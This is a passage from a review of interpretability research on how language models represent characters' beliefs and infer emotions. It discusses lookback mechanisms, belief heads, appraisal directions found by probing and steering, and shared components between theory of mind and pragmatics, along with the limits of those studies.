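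This arrangement suggests how a model could represent Anna's belief correctly and still answer a question about her wrongly, if the router selects the actual colour instead of the one she believes is right. This could be why GPT-3 tended to name an object's real location, though nobody has checked. The arrangement also fits an observation by Bortoletto and colleagues, cited by Steele and colleagues, that the reader's view appears in the earliest layers and characters' beliefs appear only at intermediate depth.

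The results for second-order beliefs are less convincing. Steele and colleagues report that these use the same slot as first-order beliefs, but they tested this with stories like one in which Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The answer is Ben's own belief, so a model that ignored Anna would get it right. A better test used a story in which one character's belief differs from what another character thinks it is. It showed a separate router for the nested belief, but only in one 14-billion-parameter model.

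Their second-order questions do provide some evidence about why models fail. Qwen2.5 7B answered 9% correctly before its developers trained it to follow instructions, and 94% afterwards. But even without that training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both reached at least 99% when the prompt set out the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. They could evidently do what the question required, but usually did not do it without that guidance.

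Smaller models may have attention heads that let them repeat a belief stated in the text but not infer one. An AI research system described in *Mechanist* (2026) identified "belief heads" in Pythia 1B, attention heads whose masking affects the model's answers about beliefs. These heads developed during training in step with the model's ability to answer such questions, and similar ones appeared in Pythia 2.8B and OLMo. Yet when Steele and colleagues asked Pythia 2.8B to infer a belief from what a character had seen, it just named the last colour mentioned.

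### Where emotion is computed

In reasoning about emotions, the corresponding intermediate steps are appraisals, which are judgements about an event, such as who was responsible for it. If models infer emotions as appraisal theory describes, their activations should represent these judgements, and changing those representations should change the emotion the model infers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) looked for both in ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used 6,800 short accounts by people who had named the emotion they felt and rated their appraisals of the event. One person wrote "A housemate came at me with a knife", named fear as the emotion, and gave a high rating for someone else's responsibility. The models chose the writer's emotion from 13 options at least about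 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers. As in the lookback study, the researchers analysed only the correct answers.

Probes identified the emotion more and more accurately up to the middle layers, then improved little. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, accuracy levelled off at layer 10. In patching experiments, copying the output of the attention heads around layers 9 to 11 from one account to another often transferred the emotion, while copying it from the first or last layers did not. At layer 9, the heads also began to attend mainly to the emotionally important words. The middle layers seem to combine emotional information from the account and determine the label. These findings held when the prompt was reworded.

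To locate the appraisals, Tak and colleagues trained probes to predict the writers' ratings from the activations. Each probe gives a direction in the activations along which the predicted rating rises. They removed the part of a direction that overlapped with the directions for other appraisals, then added the rest to the activations at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B.

The model's answers changed as the theory predicts. Increasing the sense that someone else was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it made "guilt" more common. The woman who thinks a thief took her sister's camera differs in the same way from the one who thinks she left it on a train herself. Increasing pleasantness made the model answer "joy" and "pride" more often. The same changes produced no sensible pattern when made in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones.

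So the model contains a responsibility direction that works something like a dial, which is more than one would expect if it only linked events to emotions. But the model may not use this direction when it reads normally. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals might merely accompany emotions in the network, or even result from them. One of their findings makes this plausible, since probes detect appraisals best near the final layers, well after their accuracy at detecting emotions has levelled off. If the model worked out appraisals first, one might expect probes to detect them at least as early as emotions, though a linear probe can miss information encoded in a more complicated form. One useful test would be to remove the responsibility direction from an ordinary run and see whether the model starts to confuse guilt with anger.

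The steering results also come from a single model with a billion parameters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, they wanted to explain why models sometimes seem to react emotionally themselves. A representation of anger could help a model recognise anger in a character, but finding one does not show how the model infers that the character is angry.

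### Do different social skills share components?

A listener who hears "some students passed" usually has to consider what the speaker knows, so understanding implied meaning might draw on the same mechanisms as answering questions about beliefs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, February 2026) tested this in two ways.

Researchers compared the scores of 48 open models on theory of mind and on pragmatics, the understanding of what people mean in context. Models that were good at one tended to be good at the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language ability did.

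They then borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions involved in theory of mind. The method compares activity during stories that require thinking about a mind with activity during similar stories that do not. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In the matching story, a printed bus schedule has gone out of date. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a person's false belief.

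Tsvilodub and colleagues selected up to 1% of the units in each of 20 models, choosing those whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, and set them to zero. Theory-of-mind and pragmatics scores both fell more than when the researchers switched off an equal number of units that responded least to the difference. They call this suggestive evidence that the two skills share components.

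"Suggestive" is a fair description of these results. The difference between the two kinds of removal was small compared with the overall fall in scores (for theory of mind, 0.06 against 0.25 on the statistical model's scale), so switching off supposedly irrelevant units probably did much of the same damage. Scores on general language tests showed no clear drop, but the researchers could not confirm their prediction that pragmatics would suffer more than general language. The effect came mainly from units identified using stories about beliefs and economic games. Units identified using stories about irony and deceit, which seem closest to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect.

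Removing the theory-of-mind units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where. This fits the lookbacks, whose first two steps keep track of characters, objects and contents. Some of what theory of mind and pragmatics share may therefore be the ability to track the details of a story, which both skills need, rather than a general model of other minds.

### Is a lookup a shortcut?

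For the cases they cover, these experiments rule out the crudest version of the shortcut claim, that models rely only on familiar word associations. A model that did so would not be expected to answer "beer" when researchers patch in activations from a story about tea, or to report Anna's colour after they insert a component from a sentence about a green object. The models respond to these changes as if they track who did what and whose view the question is about.

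But the mechanism is a form of lookup, and whether a lookup is a shortcut depends on the story. If Bob knows only what he did and saw, then finding his action and reporting it is a correct way to work out his belief. Hu and colleagues' comparison of a multiplication table with actual multiplication does not quite apply, because the model can do this for new combinations of people, containers and drinks. In a story with secret observers, finding what each person last saw gives wrong answers, as HopTrace's developers found when they made their program work that way. Attention-blocking experiments by You and colleagues suggest that models answer even nested questions largely by finding one relevant paragraph, and sometimes find the wrong one.

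The findings are also limited because the lookback and emotion studies examined questions that the models had answered correctly. They explain successes but provide little evidence of how often the same models use cruder methods. One network could easily have both a systematic way of tracking beliefs and a tendency to name the object's real location, and the wording of the question could partly determine which one produces the answer.

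Most of the models are also small, and the texts are short. Researchers traced or altered these processes in models with at most 14 billion parameters, except for the two large Llama models and some of those in the shared-components study. The stories about Bob and Anna are a few sentences long and have two possible answers besides "unknown". In all these experiments on beliefs and emotions in open models, the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. A reasoning model can write "Bob did not see Carla fill the cup" and refer back to that sentence later, so some of the processing that these studies traced through the layers may instead happen in its written reasoning.
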